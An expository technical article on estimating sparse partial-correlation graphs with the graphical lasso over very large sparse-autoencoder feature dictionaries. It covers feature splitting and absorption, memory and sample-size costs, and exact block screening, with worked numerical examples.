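# Estimating sparse dependency graphs over very large feature dictionaries

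## What would a dependency graph over a feature dictionary show?

A dependency graph over a feature dictionary shows which pairs of concepts inside a language model vary together directly, and which do so only because both vary with something else. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. Each feature ideally matches one concept, such as a city, a grammatical form or a kind of computer code. Two features share an edge if their activity stays correlated after removing the linear effect of all the other features. Biologists estimate the same kind of graph over genes and proteins. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, would like one for feature dictionaries, which can hold millions of features. The standard estimator was designed for problems with hundreds or thousands of variables, so every practical method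 at this size is an approximation. Every approximation loses, invents or weakens some edges, and whether those errors matter depends on what the edges mean.

### Features and their activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual positions in that list, called neurons, rarely have one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

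A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull those directions apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The result is the feature's activation on that token, and the feature fires when its activation is above zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results to approximate x. Training minimises the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. In dictionaries of up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average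 token.

The result is a very large table, with a row for every token and a column for every feature. Researchers mostly read it one column at a time, labeling each feature after looking at the text on which it fires. These labels don't show how the features relate. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, point out that related ideas are scattered over many features and that a single sentence can activate thousands of them. For example, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of one million features, two in the dictionary of four million, and eleven in the largest. The eleven labels don't show which of these features fire together, which exclude each other, and which have a link to some other topic that the rest lack.

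### Correlation with and without a direct link

The obvious way to relate two columns is to compute their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. For p features, the covariances form a p × p matrix, and dividing each by the two features' standard deviations gives correlations. But covariance includes both direct and indirect dependence, as *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs* (Shrivastava and Chajewska, 2024) illustrates this with students. Studying raises grades and grades raise the chance of graduating, so studying correlates with graduating. But once a student's grades are known, knowing how much they studied does not help predict whether they will graduate.

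Three features can form the same kind of chain. Suppose A fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, B on San Francisco in general, and C on technology start-ups. If A and C each have a correlation of 0.5 with B and are related only through B, then their correlation with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a graph of raw correlations would connect the bridge feature to the start-up feature.

The precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix, removes that link. With each feature scaled to a variance of one, the inverse has 1.33, 1.67 and 1.33 on its diagonal, and these entries off it:

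| Pair | Correlation | Entry of Θ | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| B–C | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| A–C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the formula that *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026) applies to protein networks:

partial correlation of i and j = −Θij / √(Θii Θjj)

For A and B that is 0.67 / √(1.33 × 1.67), or 0.45. Shrivastava and Chajewska also give the definition behind the formula. For A and C, it is the correlation between the errors left after predicting each by linear regression from all the features other than A and C. In the chain, the best prediction of both A and C is half of B, so the covariance of the errors is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25, which is zero.

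For variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, a zero entry in Θ means that two variables are independent given all the others. Feature activations are mostly zero and so are not Gaussian, which means a zero entry in Θ shows only that two features have no linear relationship once the others are accounted for.

"All the others" refers only to the other features in the dictionary. If the SAE never learned feature B, the calculation can't hold B fixed, and A and C get an edge of 0.25. Dictionaries do have such gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

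### The graphical lasso

With real data, we have only the sample covariance matrix S, computed from n tokens, and its inverse almost never contains an exact zero. Suppose the sample in the example gives A and C a correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.25. Inverting S then gives them a partial correlation of 0.04, a false edge caused by noise alone. With p features, this can happen in p(p − 1)/2 pairs.

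The standard remedy is the graphical lasso, which picks the matrix Θ that minimises

−log det Θ + tr(SΘ) + λ Σ|Θij|

The trace term, tr(SΘ), measures how badly Θ fits the observed covariances. Minimizing it alone would drive Θ to zero. The log-determinant term prevents this because it grows without limit as Θ approaches a matrix that has no inverse. The sum of these two terms is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants, and the inverse of S minimizes it when that inverse exists. The last term adds a penalty of λ times the absolute value of each entry. This penalty grows at the same rate for small entries as for large ones, so entries that improve the fit too little end at exactly zero. Shrivastava and Chajewska penalize only the off-diagonal entries, while Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2008), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, also penalize the diagonal.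 The arithmetic below uses the off-diagonal version.

λ sets the number of edges, but in the noisy example no value of λ removes the false edge between A and C without also weakening the two true edges. At λ = 0.1 the false edge remains. At λ = 0.2 it disappears, but the true edges shrink from 0.43 to 0.29. At λ = 0.5 the graph has no edges.

The data also do not always determine a single value of λ. Friedman and colleagues drew the graph of 11 proteins, measured in 7,466 cells, at 12 different penalties. One of these graphs matched about half of the edges and non-edges in a directed network that other researchers had fitted to the same cells. When they chose λ by predicting held-out cells, the best choice was no penalty at all, which they attributed to having so many cells and so few proteins. A feature dictionary is the opposite case, with few samples relative to the number of features.

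### The edges researchers look for

The most common reason to want such a graph is to find near-duplicate features. These come from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower or almost identical features for a concept that had one feature in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Split features that overlap should have a strong positive edge between them. But the letter and digit features largely fire on different tokens, and a graph built token by token will not show that such features belong together.

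Near-duplicates also distort the edges between them and other features. Suppose B has a near-duplicate, B′, that correlates with it at 0.95, and A correlates with each of them at 0.5. Holding B′ fixed leaves a partial correlation of only 0.09 between A and B. The duplicate doesn't change how closely the two concepts are related, but it makes the edge weak enough to be missed in any ranking by strength.

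A dependency graph could also show which features are parents and children of each other. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls one feature the parent of another if it fires every time the other does, as a "dog" feature should whenever a "labrador" feature fires. Co-firing does not identify such pairs reliably. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". A co-firing test identified a feature that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat" as its child, because the time feature was weakly active on those tokens. The paper also describes a feature with no evident meaning that fires on 20% of all tokens and so appears to be the parent of most of the interpretable features checked.

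Correlation does give that last kind of false parent a low score. If the child fires on one token in a thousand, its on–off pattern has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the parent's. But true parents score almost as low. If labradors account for one in a hundred of the tokens about dogs, the correlation between "labrador" and "dog" is about 0.1.

Absorption is a worse problem for parent and child edges. It occurs when a general feature stays off because a more specific feature fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens starting with the letter S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Training encourages this because it penalizes two active features more than one. They found absorption in all of the hundreds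 of SAEs they tested.

Their toy experiment lets us calculate how absorption changes an edge. Their data had four known features, including a parent that fired 25% of the time and a child that fired 5% of the time, always with the parent. The on–off patterns of these two true features correlate at +0.40. The SAE learned a parent that switches off whenever the child is on, so the learned pair correlates at −0.11. The other two features fire independently, so the partial correlations are the same. A researcher looking for hierarchies among the positive edges would miss this pair, which would appear instead among the features that exclude each other.

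Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that this is expected. He derives that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active, and that splitting and absorption are two ways of turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. He checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 active features in a GPT-2 Small SAE and found none that violated his condition. But that check used text like the SAE's training data. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and they tended to be hierarchical. Whether a parent-child edge appears can therefore depend on which tokens went into S.

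Mutually exclusive features also occur without any absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with an upper-case "L", and no token can start with both. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted co-firing in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and found many pairs that fire together much less often than independent features would. These pairs should have negative edges, but very weak ones. Two features that each fire on one token in a thousand, and never on the same one, have a correlation of −0.001. In a sample of a million tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about that size.

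Some features combine into a phrase or a fact. Clarke and colleagues found a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" that fire together on "many of", and the balance between them shifts as the text moves towards "almost all of". Templeton and colleagues suggest that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City even if the city had no feature of its own. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts groups of co-firing features for concepts and for relations, and shows that amplifying one group of each kind together changes the model's output to reflect both. This is good evidence that some groups of co-firing features work as units, at least on the few prompts the groups came from.

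The last kind, bridge edges, connect modules, which are groups of features that link mostly to one another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features which fire together form groups by topic. When one document followed another, a feature's usual partners were more active if the new document stayed on the same subject than if it changed subject, while randomly chosen features showed no such difference. In a biology textbook, a feature for oxygen in the blood might link a module on breathing to a module on circulation. Winnicki and colleagues built a graph from such a textbook and found concepts that connect neighbouring topics, although their edges count shared sentences and do not hold other features fixed. Because bridge edges are few by definition, a method can miss all of them and still get most of the graph right.

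### Cosine similarity, raw correlation and circuits

Three other ways of linking features produce pictures that look much like a dependency graph. The first is cosine similarity between the decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ, which uses no text. Templeton and colleagues found that features with nearby directions tend to concern similar concepts, but two features with unrelated directions can still fire together all the time.

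Raw correlation does use the text, but it keeps every indirect link, including the one between the bridge and the start-ups. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a workshop paper, estimates approximate dependency graphs for SAEs on Google's Gemma models and reports that neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw correlation explains them well.

A causal circuit is a claim that changing one component changes another, or changes the output. Researchers have to intervene to test such a claim, as Chanin and colleagues did when they set the "short" feature to zero and measured how much less the model favoured S as the word's first letter. A partial correlation comes from observation only and has no direction. Within a single dictionary, no feature even acts on any other, because the encoder computes them all at once from the same activation vector. An edge between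 "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge" may reflect how people write about the city, how the model represents it, or how the SAE happened to divide the two concepts, and researchers cannot tell which from the estimate of Θ alone.

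## How large is the estimation problem?

The difficulty of estimating a dependency graph depends mostly on p, the number of features, and on how rarely each feature fires. Published dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to 34 million. A table of the covariances between all pairs of features fits on a laptop for the smallest dictionary but would fill petabytes for the largest. In the largest, most pairs also fire together too rarely for anyone to tell whether they do so less often than chance would predict.

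### Published dictionaries

The largest dictionaries with published sizes date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving about 12 million live features in the largest.

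Newer dictionaries are mostly smaller. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) used a dictionary of 2 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but across all the model's layers. Those features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to replace the model's neurons rather than to rewrite one activation vector.

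Publicly available dictionaries have at most about a million features per layer. Dictionaries in Google's first Gemma Scope release have from 16,384 to about 1 million features, according to AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the model card. For Gemma 2 27B, the largest model covered, the release offers 131,072 features at each of three layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the newer Gemma 3 models with the same range of sizes and an average of 10 to 150 active features per token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active per token. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for browsing features, lists a 65,000-feature dictionary that Decode Research released for Gemma 4 in May 2026.

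Each of these counts is for one layer. Qwen-Scope has a separate dictionary of about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, so a graph that joined all the layers would have about 5 million nodes.

### Memory for every pair

A dense covariance matrix stores all p² entries, including any zeros, and each entry takes 4 bytes as a 32-bit number.

| Features | Pairs | Dense 32-bit matrix |
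|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 69 GB |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 4 TB |
| 12 million | 72 trillion | 576 TB |
| 34 million | 578 trillion | 4.6 PB |

The matrix is symmetric, so storing each pair once halves these figures. Even then, only the matrix in the first row fits comfortably in the memory of a single large server. The third row is the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary without its dead features. Dropping them shrinks the matrix by a factor of eight and loses no information, because a feature that never fires in the sample has no variance and therefore no correlations.

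### Adding up only the pairs that fire

Filling the matrix takes computation as well as memory. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, estimate that computing a covariance matrix takes about n × p² operations, because each of the n samples contributes to every pair. For feature activations, nearly all of those contributions are zero.

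Suppose only three features fire on a token, with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. The products for the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0.5, and every other pair in the dictionary has a product of zero. In the samples used to build one early dependency graph for the Gemma 2 27B dictionary, about 134 features fired on an average token. That leaves about 8,900 pairs to update (134 × 133 / 2) out of 8.6 billion. Over a billion tokens, a program that skips the zeros does about 9 trillion multiplications instead of 9 quintillion.

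The saving shrinks quickly as more features fire, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. Ten active features give 45 pairs per token, and 300 give about 45,000.

These sums give the second-moment matrix M, whose entry Mij is the average product of the activations of features i and j. The covariance also requires subtracting the means:

Sij = Mij − mᵢmⱼ

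Here mᵢ is the average activation of feature i. The subtraction makes almost every entry of S nonzero, since two features that never fire together have a covariance of −mᵢmⱼ. But the products mᵢmⱼ form a rank-one matrix, which the p means describe completely, so a program can store only M and the means and compute entries of S as it needs them.

Winnicki and colleagues counted co-firings in much the same way. They recorded whether each feature was present in each sentence, put the results in a matrix X with one row per sentence, and computed XᵀX, which gives the number of sentences each pair of features shares. They had first cut a dictionary of 65,000 features down to those relevant to biology, so their matrix was much smaller than one covering the full dictionary.

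Skipping zeros always saves arithmetic, but it saves memory only while most pairs have never fired together. If all 131,072 features fired equally often, each would fire about once in 980 tokens, and two independent features would fire together about once in a million. After a million tokens, roughly 65% of all pairs would have an entry. A sparse matrix also stores an index for each entry, so by then it would be larger than a dense matrix that stores each pair once. Real firing rates are uneven, which leaves more pairs empty, but very frequent features fill their rows quickly. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries with a penalty on such features and eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

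With a large sample, storing the activations often takes less space than building M. At 8 bytes for each active feature (4 for its number in the dictionary and 4 for its activation), 134 features take about 1.1 KB per token, or 1.1 TB for a billion tokens. The space needed per token depends only on how many features fire. The 34-million-feature dictionary, with fewer than 300 active per token, would therefore need at most 2.4 TB for a billion tokens, compared with 4.6 PB for its dense covariance matrix. A program can then compute any row of S from the stored activations when a method needs it.

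### How many tokens an edge needs

Tokens are easy to collect, and a sample can contain far more of them than the dictionary has features. McDougall and colleagues measured firing rates on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. But tokens on which two particular features both fire are scarce.

If two independent features fire on fractions r and s of n tokens, they should fire together on n × r × s tokens by chance. The table gives the expected counts for a billion tokens.

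| | Each fires once in 1,000 tokens | Each fires once in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Firings of each feature | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Joint firings if independent | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Joint firings if mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 |
| Joint firings if they share a tenth of their firings | 100,000 | 1,000 |

All three relationships are easy to tell apart for the more common features. An independent pair would essentially never produce zero joint firings when 1,000 are expected. But an independent pair of the rarer features has a 90% chance of producing zero, so a researcher who sees no joint firings learns almost nothing. No estimator can recover a negative edge from such a sample, even with unlimited memory.

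Positive edges are much easier to detect. If two of the rare features share a tenth of their firings, they fire together 10,000 times as often as chance predicts. Much weaker links are also detectable. In a dictionary of a million such features, about 48 billion pairs would fire together at least once by chance in a billion tokens, but probably none would do so eight times. Eight shared firings out of 10,000 is a correlation of only 0.0008. A single shared firing is no evidence of an edge, and recording all the pairs that fire together by chance would take hundreds of gigabytes.

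More tokens help detect mutual exclusion, but the number required is large. To rule out independence for one pair at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs a sample large enough that independent features would be expected to fire together at least three times. That is 3 million tokens for features that fire once in 1,000 tokens and 30 billion for features that fire once in 100,000. But with 8.6 billion pairs to test, a 5% error rate could produce 430 million false exclusions. To keep the expected number of errors below one, the sample must be large enough for 23 expected joint firings per pair, which means 23 million tokens for the common features and 230 billion for the rare ones. For comparison, Google trained the first Gemma Scope dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each.

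Both firing rates are realistic. The average feature in the Gemma 2 27B dictionary fires about once in 1,000 tokens. In a dictionary of a million features with 10 active per token (the sparsest setting in Gemma Scope 2), the average feature fires about once in 100,000 tokens. Most features fire less often than the average, because a few frequent ones raise it.

The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For their largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. If a feature fires only when its concept is mentioned, two such features would fire on the same token by chance about once in 144 trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that the data needed to train a dictionary grows in proportion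 to its number of features, assuming the SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept. The data needed to observe two of its rarest features firing together by chance grows with the square of that number.

One way around this is to count over longer stretches of text. A billion tokens make about 977,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. If the 10,000 firings of a rare feature were spread evenly, it would appear in about 1% of the passages. Two such features that fire independently would share about 100 passages, enough to notice if a pair never appeared together. But features tend to fire in bursts, because a passage about a topic mentions it repeatedly. With ten firings in each passage where a feature appears, the expected overlap falls from 100 passages to one.

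Longer units also change what an edge means. Two features may be linked just because they belong to the same subject. The letter and digit features for base64, which don't fire on the same token, would become positively linked because they appear in the same passages. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson go further and train an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. Its features describe the whole turn, and because a turn can run to thousands of tokens, the same text supplies far fewer rows.

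These figures cover only joint firings and treat tokens as independent draws, although neighbouring tokens are not independent. Estimating partial correlations takes more data because it also requires holding the other features fixed. Without a penalty, it requires more tokens than features, since S otherwise has no inverse. The graphical lasso can produce an estimate from fewer tokens, but its penalty cannot make up for joint firings missing from the sample.

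### The cost of solving for Θ

Once S is available, the graphical lasso still has to find Θ. Mazumder and Hastie estimate that the original algorithm by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani takes about p³ operations when the graph is fairly sparse and up to p⁴ when it is dense. Most of the other solvers they reviewed also take about p³ operations or more. They concluded that the problem was "almost impractical" for p much larger than 2,000.

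Hardware has improved greatly since 2011. The table below shows how long p³ and p⁴ operations would take at 100 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of one modern graphics processor.

| Features | p³ operations | p⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 23 seconds | 34 days |
| 1 million | 3 hours | 320 years |
| 34 million | 12 years | 420 million years |

These times are optimistic. They leave out constant factors, and an algorithm that updates one row at a time cannot fully use a graphics processor. Some solvers need p³ operations per iteration, and researchers usually have to repeat the fit for several values of λ. Still, fitting 131,072 features no longer looks hopeless for a well-equipped laboratory. At a million features, the dense matrices are the first obstacle, because a general solver holds several at once and each takes 4 TB.

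That obstacle remains with sparse activations, because the original algorithm works on W, the inverse of Θ, and W is usually dense even when Θ is sparse. In a connected graph, nearly every pair of features has some indirect link, like the one between the bridge and start-up features, which had a correlation of 0.25 but a zero in Θ. A graph of 34 million features with ten edges each would take about 2 GB to store, and the activations it came from a few terabytes, but W would take 4.6 PB. Solvers that handle a million variables do so by never storing all of W at once.

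## Which parts of the problem can be separated exactly?

A graphical lasso problem often separates into smaller problems which, solved one at a time, give exactly the same answer as the whole. A program can find them before fitting anything, just by comparing each covariance with the penalty λ. This method, called exact screening, loses no accuracy at a given λ, but it saves work only when λ is large enough to break the dictionary into small groups, and a λ that large also rules out many edges.

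### Comparing covariances with λ

The simplest part to separate is a single feature, which has no edges in the fitted graph if and only if its covariance with every other feature is at most λ in absolute value. This condition, called the node rule, lets a solver set isolated features aside. When the penalty covers the diagonal, the only nonzero entry in an isolated feature's row of Θ is 1/(Sii + λ).

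The component theorem extends the rule to groups. If we link features i and j whenever |Sij| > λ, the features split into connected components, which are groups where a path of links joins every pair. Mazumder and Hastie proved that the edges of the fitted graph divide the features into exactly the same components, so each component can be fitted separately as a block. Witten, Friedman and Simon found the theorem independently in *New Insights and Faster Computations for the Graphical Lasso*.

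Links and edges are not the same thing. A program can read the links straight off S, but it has to estimate the edges.

### Why the blocks are exact

The proof uses the conditions that hold at the minimum of the graphical lasso objective. Mazumder and Hastie (2012), in *The Graphical Lasso*, write them in terms of W, the inverse of Θ. For each pair of features:

- if Θij > 0, then Wij = Sij + λ
- if Θij < 0, then Wij = Sij − λ
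- if Θij = 0, then |Sij − Wij| ≤ λ

The diagonal entry Wii equals Sii + λ if the penalty covers the diagonal and Sii otherwise. The objective has only one minimum, so any matrix that meets all these conditions is the solution.

Suppose the links form two components, and we solve the graphical lasso on each one separately and place the two solutions in a single matrix with zeros between the components. Its inverse also has zeros between the components. Pairs within a component meet the conditions because each smaller problem is solved. For a pair in different components, Θij and Wij are both zero, so the third condition becomes |Sij| ≤ λ, which holds because no link joins the two components. The combined matrix is therefore the solution to the full problem, and no edge joins the components.

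Suppose instead that the edges of the solution form two components. Θ and W are then both zero between them, and the third condition again gives |Sij| ≤ λ for every pair with one feature in each component. So no link joins the two components, and the links and edges must give the same partition.

The argument doesn't use the diagonal, so it holds whether or not the diagonal is penalized. It also works if each pair has its own penalty λij. But it does need a penalty on absolute values, which lets Θij stay at zero over a range of covariances. *Scalable Algorithms for Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization* (Atchadé, Mazumder and Chen, 2015) extends the theorem to a penalty that mixes absolute values with squares. If a share α of the penalty is on absolute values, the cutoff for a link falls from λ to αλ, so more pairs are linked and the blocks merge as α shrinks.

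### A worked example

Suppose four standardised features have correlations S₁₂ = 0.6 and S₃₄ = 0.5, and every other correlation is at most 0.2 in absolute value. At λ = 0.3, the only links are between features 1 and 2 and between features 3 and 4, so the blocks are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

In the first block, Θ₁₂ is negative because the features are positively related, so W₁₂ = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. With the diagonal penalised, W₁₁ and W₂₂ are both 1.3. A block of two has no other features to condition on, so the fitted partial correlation is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. For features 3 and 4 it is 0.2/1.3, or about 0.15. Without the diagonal penalty, these would be 0.3 and 0.2. The four pairs that cross between the blocks have fitted partial correlations of exactly zero.

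Adding features 5 and 6 creates a chain of weak links between the two blocks, with S₂₅ = 0.28, S₅₆ = 0.26 and S₃₆ = 0.27. Their other correlations are also at most 0.2.

| λ | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| 0.275 | {1, 2, 5}, {3, 4}, {6} |
| 0.265 | {1, 2, 5}, {3, 4, 6} |
| 0.25 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |

At λ = 0.25 all six features are in one block, although features 1 and 2 are no more correlated with 3 and 4 than before. The edge between 5 and 6 has a fitted partial correlation of only about 0.008, but because of it the solver has to fit all six features together.

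Mazumder and Hastie also proved that blocks can merge but never split as λ falls. A researcher who has found the blocks at one λ can therefore fit each block on a separate machine for every larger λ. However, an edge inside a block can disappear as λ falls.

Links inside a block are also a poor guide to its edges. In the earlier noisy example, the correlation of 0.28 between the bridge and start-up features is a link at λ = 0.2, but the fitted graph has no edge there. The fitted graph can also have an edge where there is no link. If two features each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and none with each other, the fit at λ = 0.1, with the diagonal unpenalised, gives the uncorrelated pair a partial correlation of −0.41. The links therefore determine only the partition, and the solver still has to fit the edges within each block.

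### How much time it saves

If a solver takes p³ operations for p features, splitting the features into K equal blocks divides the work by K². A dictionary of 131,072 features split into 128 blocks of 1,024 would need about 16,000 times fewer operations, and the dense matrices would shrink from 69 GB to about 0.5 GB.

Mazumder and Hastie timed the original graphical lasso algorithm on three sets of gene measurements. The first two rows below are totals over ten values of λ, and the last two are averages per value.

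| Genes | Average size of largest block | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.02 seconds | 3,866 seconds |
| 2,000 | 727 | 413 seconds | 13,214 seconds |
| 4,718 | 330 | 4.9 seconds | not feasible |
| 24,481 | 461 | 15.4 seconds | not feasible |

Once S was available, finding the blocks took less than 0.2 seconds in every case. The speed-up fell from about 190,000 times to 32 times when the largest block grew to about a third of the genes. For 30,000 genes, Witten and colleagues report that a fit takes a few minutes if most genes have no edges, and that scanning S takes up most of that time.

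For a feature dictionary, the scan is the larger job, but sparse activations make it much shorter. If two features never fire together and neither fires on more than 10% of tokens, as in Gemma Scope 2, their correlation cannot be below −0.11. A program that works with correlations can therefore skip every such pair when λ is above 0.11. It can go through S row by row, merging groups when a new link joins them, and store only each feature's group.

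### The giant block

These separations don't help if most features end up in a single block. Witten and colleagues show this in a simulation with 2,000 variables, choosing λ so that half were isolated. When the variables were independent, the fit took 331 seconds without screening, 58 seconds with the node rule and 2.3 seconds with the component theorem. When every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the times were 469, 77 and 82 seconds. Here the connected variables mostly formed one block, so looking for further blocks saved no time.

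Giant blocks are common because a single link is enough to merge two groups, even if their other members are only weakly related. Tan, Witten and Shojaie (2013), in *The cluster graphical lasso for improved estimation of Gaussian graphical models*, proved that the blocks of the graphical lasso are exactly the clusters that single-linkage clustering produces. That method starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most strongly correlated pair of features between them. The blocks are the groups left when no correlation between groups exceeds λ.

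Single linkage has a well-known weakness called chaining, in which one cluster keeps growing as features join it one by one. In a four-variable example from Tan and colleagues, variables 1 and 2 merge at a correlation of 0.8. Variable 3 joins them at 0.6 because of its correlation with variable 1, and variable 4 joins at 0.3, although its correlation with variable 3 is only 0.1. Chaining usually produces one very large cluster and many tiny ones. *A Component Lasso* (2013) also criticizes single linkage for producing long, stringy clusters and blocks of very unequal size.

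Tan and colleagues found this in real data too. They fitted a graphical lasso to 100 words from 544 student web pages, with λ set to give 158 edges, and so many of the words fell into one component that the graph was hard to interpret. In a set of 39 plant genes, with 85 edges, most of the genes were in a single component. Raising λ breaks up these components, but it also leaves many isolated nodes and small groups with only a few edges each, because the same λ controls both the blocks and the edges inside them. Tan and colleagues instead choose the blocks with a different clustering method, which can split a connected component, so the separation is no longer exact.

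A tiny fraction of the possible links is enough to create a giant block in a large dictionary. If links were placed at random, a giant block would start to form when the average feature had one link. For 131,072 features, that is about 65,500 links, or one pair in 131,000. Real links are not random, because features that correlate with the same third feature often correlate with each other, and links inside an existing group do not enlarge it. A real dictionary could therefore have more links before a giant block forms, but λ would still have to exclude nearly every pair to prevent one.

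### When the computer chooses λ

Mazumder and Hastie suggest finding the smallest λ at which no block is too large for one machine. For the 24,481 genes, they chose values of λ that kept the largest block below about 500 genes. The fit at each λ is exact, but the machine's capacity limits how small λ can be, and therefore which edges can appear in the graph.

A heavy penalty is easy to defend for genes. Mazumder and Hastie point out that gene studies have at most a few hundred samples, so they need one to control noise anyway. The theory that Tan and colleagues use sets the penalty in proportion to √(log p / n). Without the constants, this is about 0.19 for 24,481 genes and 295 samples, and about 0.0001 for 131,072 features and a billion tokens. The second figure is probably too low, because the theory assumes well-behaved data and feature activations are far from Gaussian. Even so, fitting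 a dictionary at λ = 0.3 would mean choosing the penalty to suit the computer's limits rather than the noise in the data.

Such a λ would remove some kinds of edge much more often than others. Near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95 would keep their edge. A "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature with a correlation of 0.1 could have an edge only if a chain of stronger correlations put them in the same block. The same is true of mutually exclusive features, whose negative correlations are usually even weaker. Bridge edges between blocks would all be zero, whatever their true strength.

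### Rare features and raw covariances

The examples so far use standardised features, each with a variance of one. On raw activations, the node rule isolates rare features because their variances are tiny. A feature that fires with an activation of 1 on one token in 100,000 has a variance of about 0.00001, so its covariance with an exact duplicate is also about 0.00001. Two features that each fire with an activation of 1 on a tenth of all tokens have variances of 0.09, so even a correlation of 0.02 gives them a much larger covariance, 0.0018.

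At λ = 0.001, the graph would link the barely related common features but not the rare duplicates. The rare feature could not have an edge to any other feature, because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which here is at most 0.00095. A diagonal penalty would also make the rare feature's fitted variance 0.00101, about a hundred times too large.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which turns S into a matrix of correlations. The rare duplicates then have a correlation of 1 and are linked at any λ below 1. But standardising can make some graphs harder to recover. Carter, Rossell and Smith (2021), in *Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO*, simulated 100 samples of 50 variables whose true graph was a star, with 49 variables each connected only to the hub. A wide range of λ separated the true edges from the false ones on the raw data, but no λ recovered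 the true graph on the standardised data.

The covariances help explain this. In the raw data, the hub's covariance with each of the other variables is about 7.1, while the covariance between any two of those variables is 1. After standardising, the two figures are 0.71 and 0.5, so the true edges stand out much less. *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO* (Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for reliable recovery of a star in large samples: twice the size of the hub's off-diagonal entries in Θ, divided by the diagonal entry of the outer variables, must be below one. For this star the ratio is 0.28 on the raw data and 1.41 after standardising. A general feature with many specific children would form a similar hub, so standardising could hide the hierarchies researchers are looking for.

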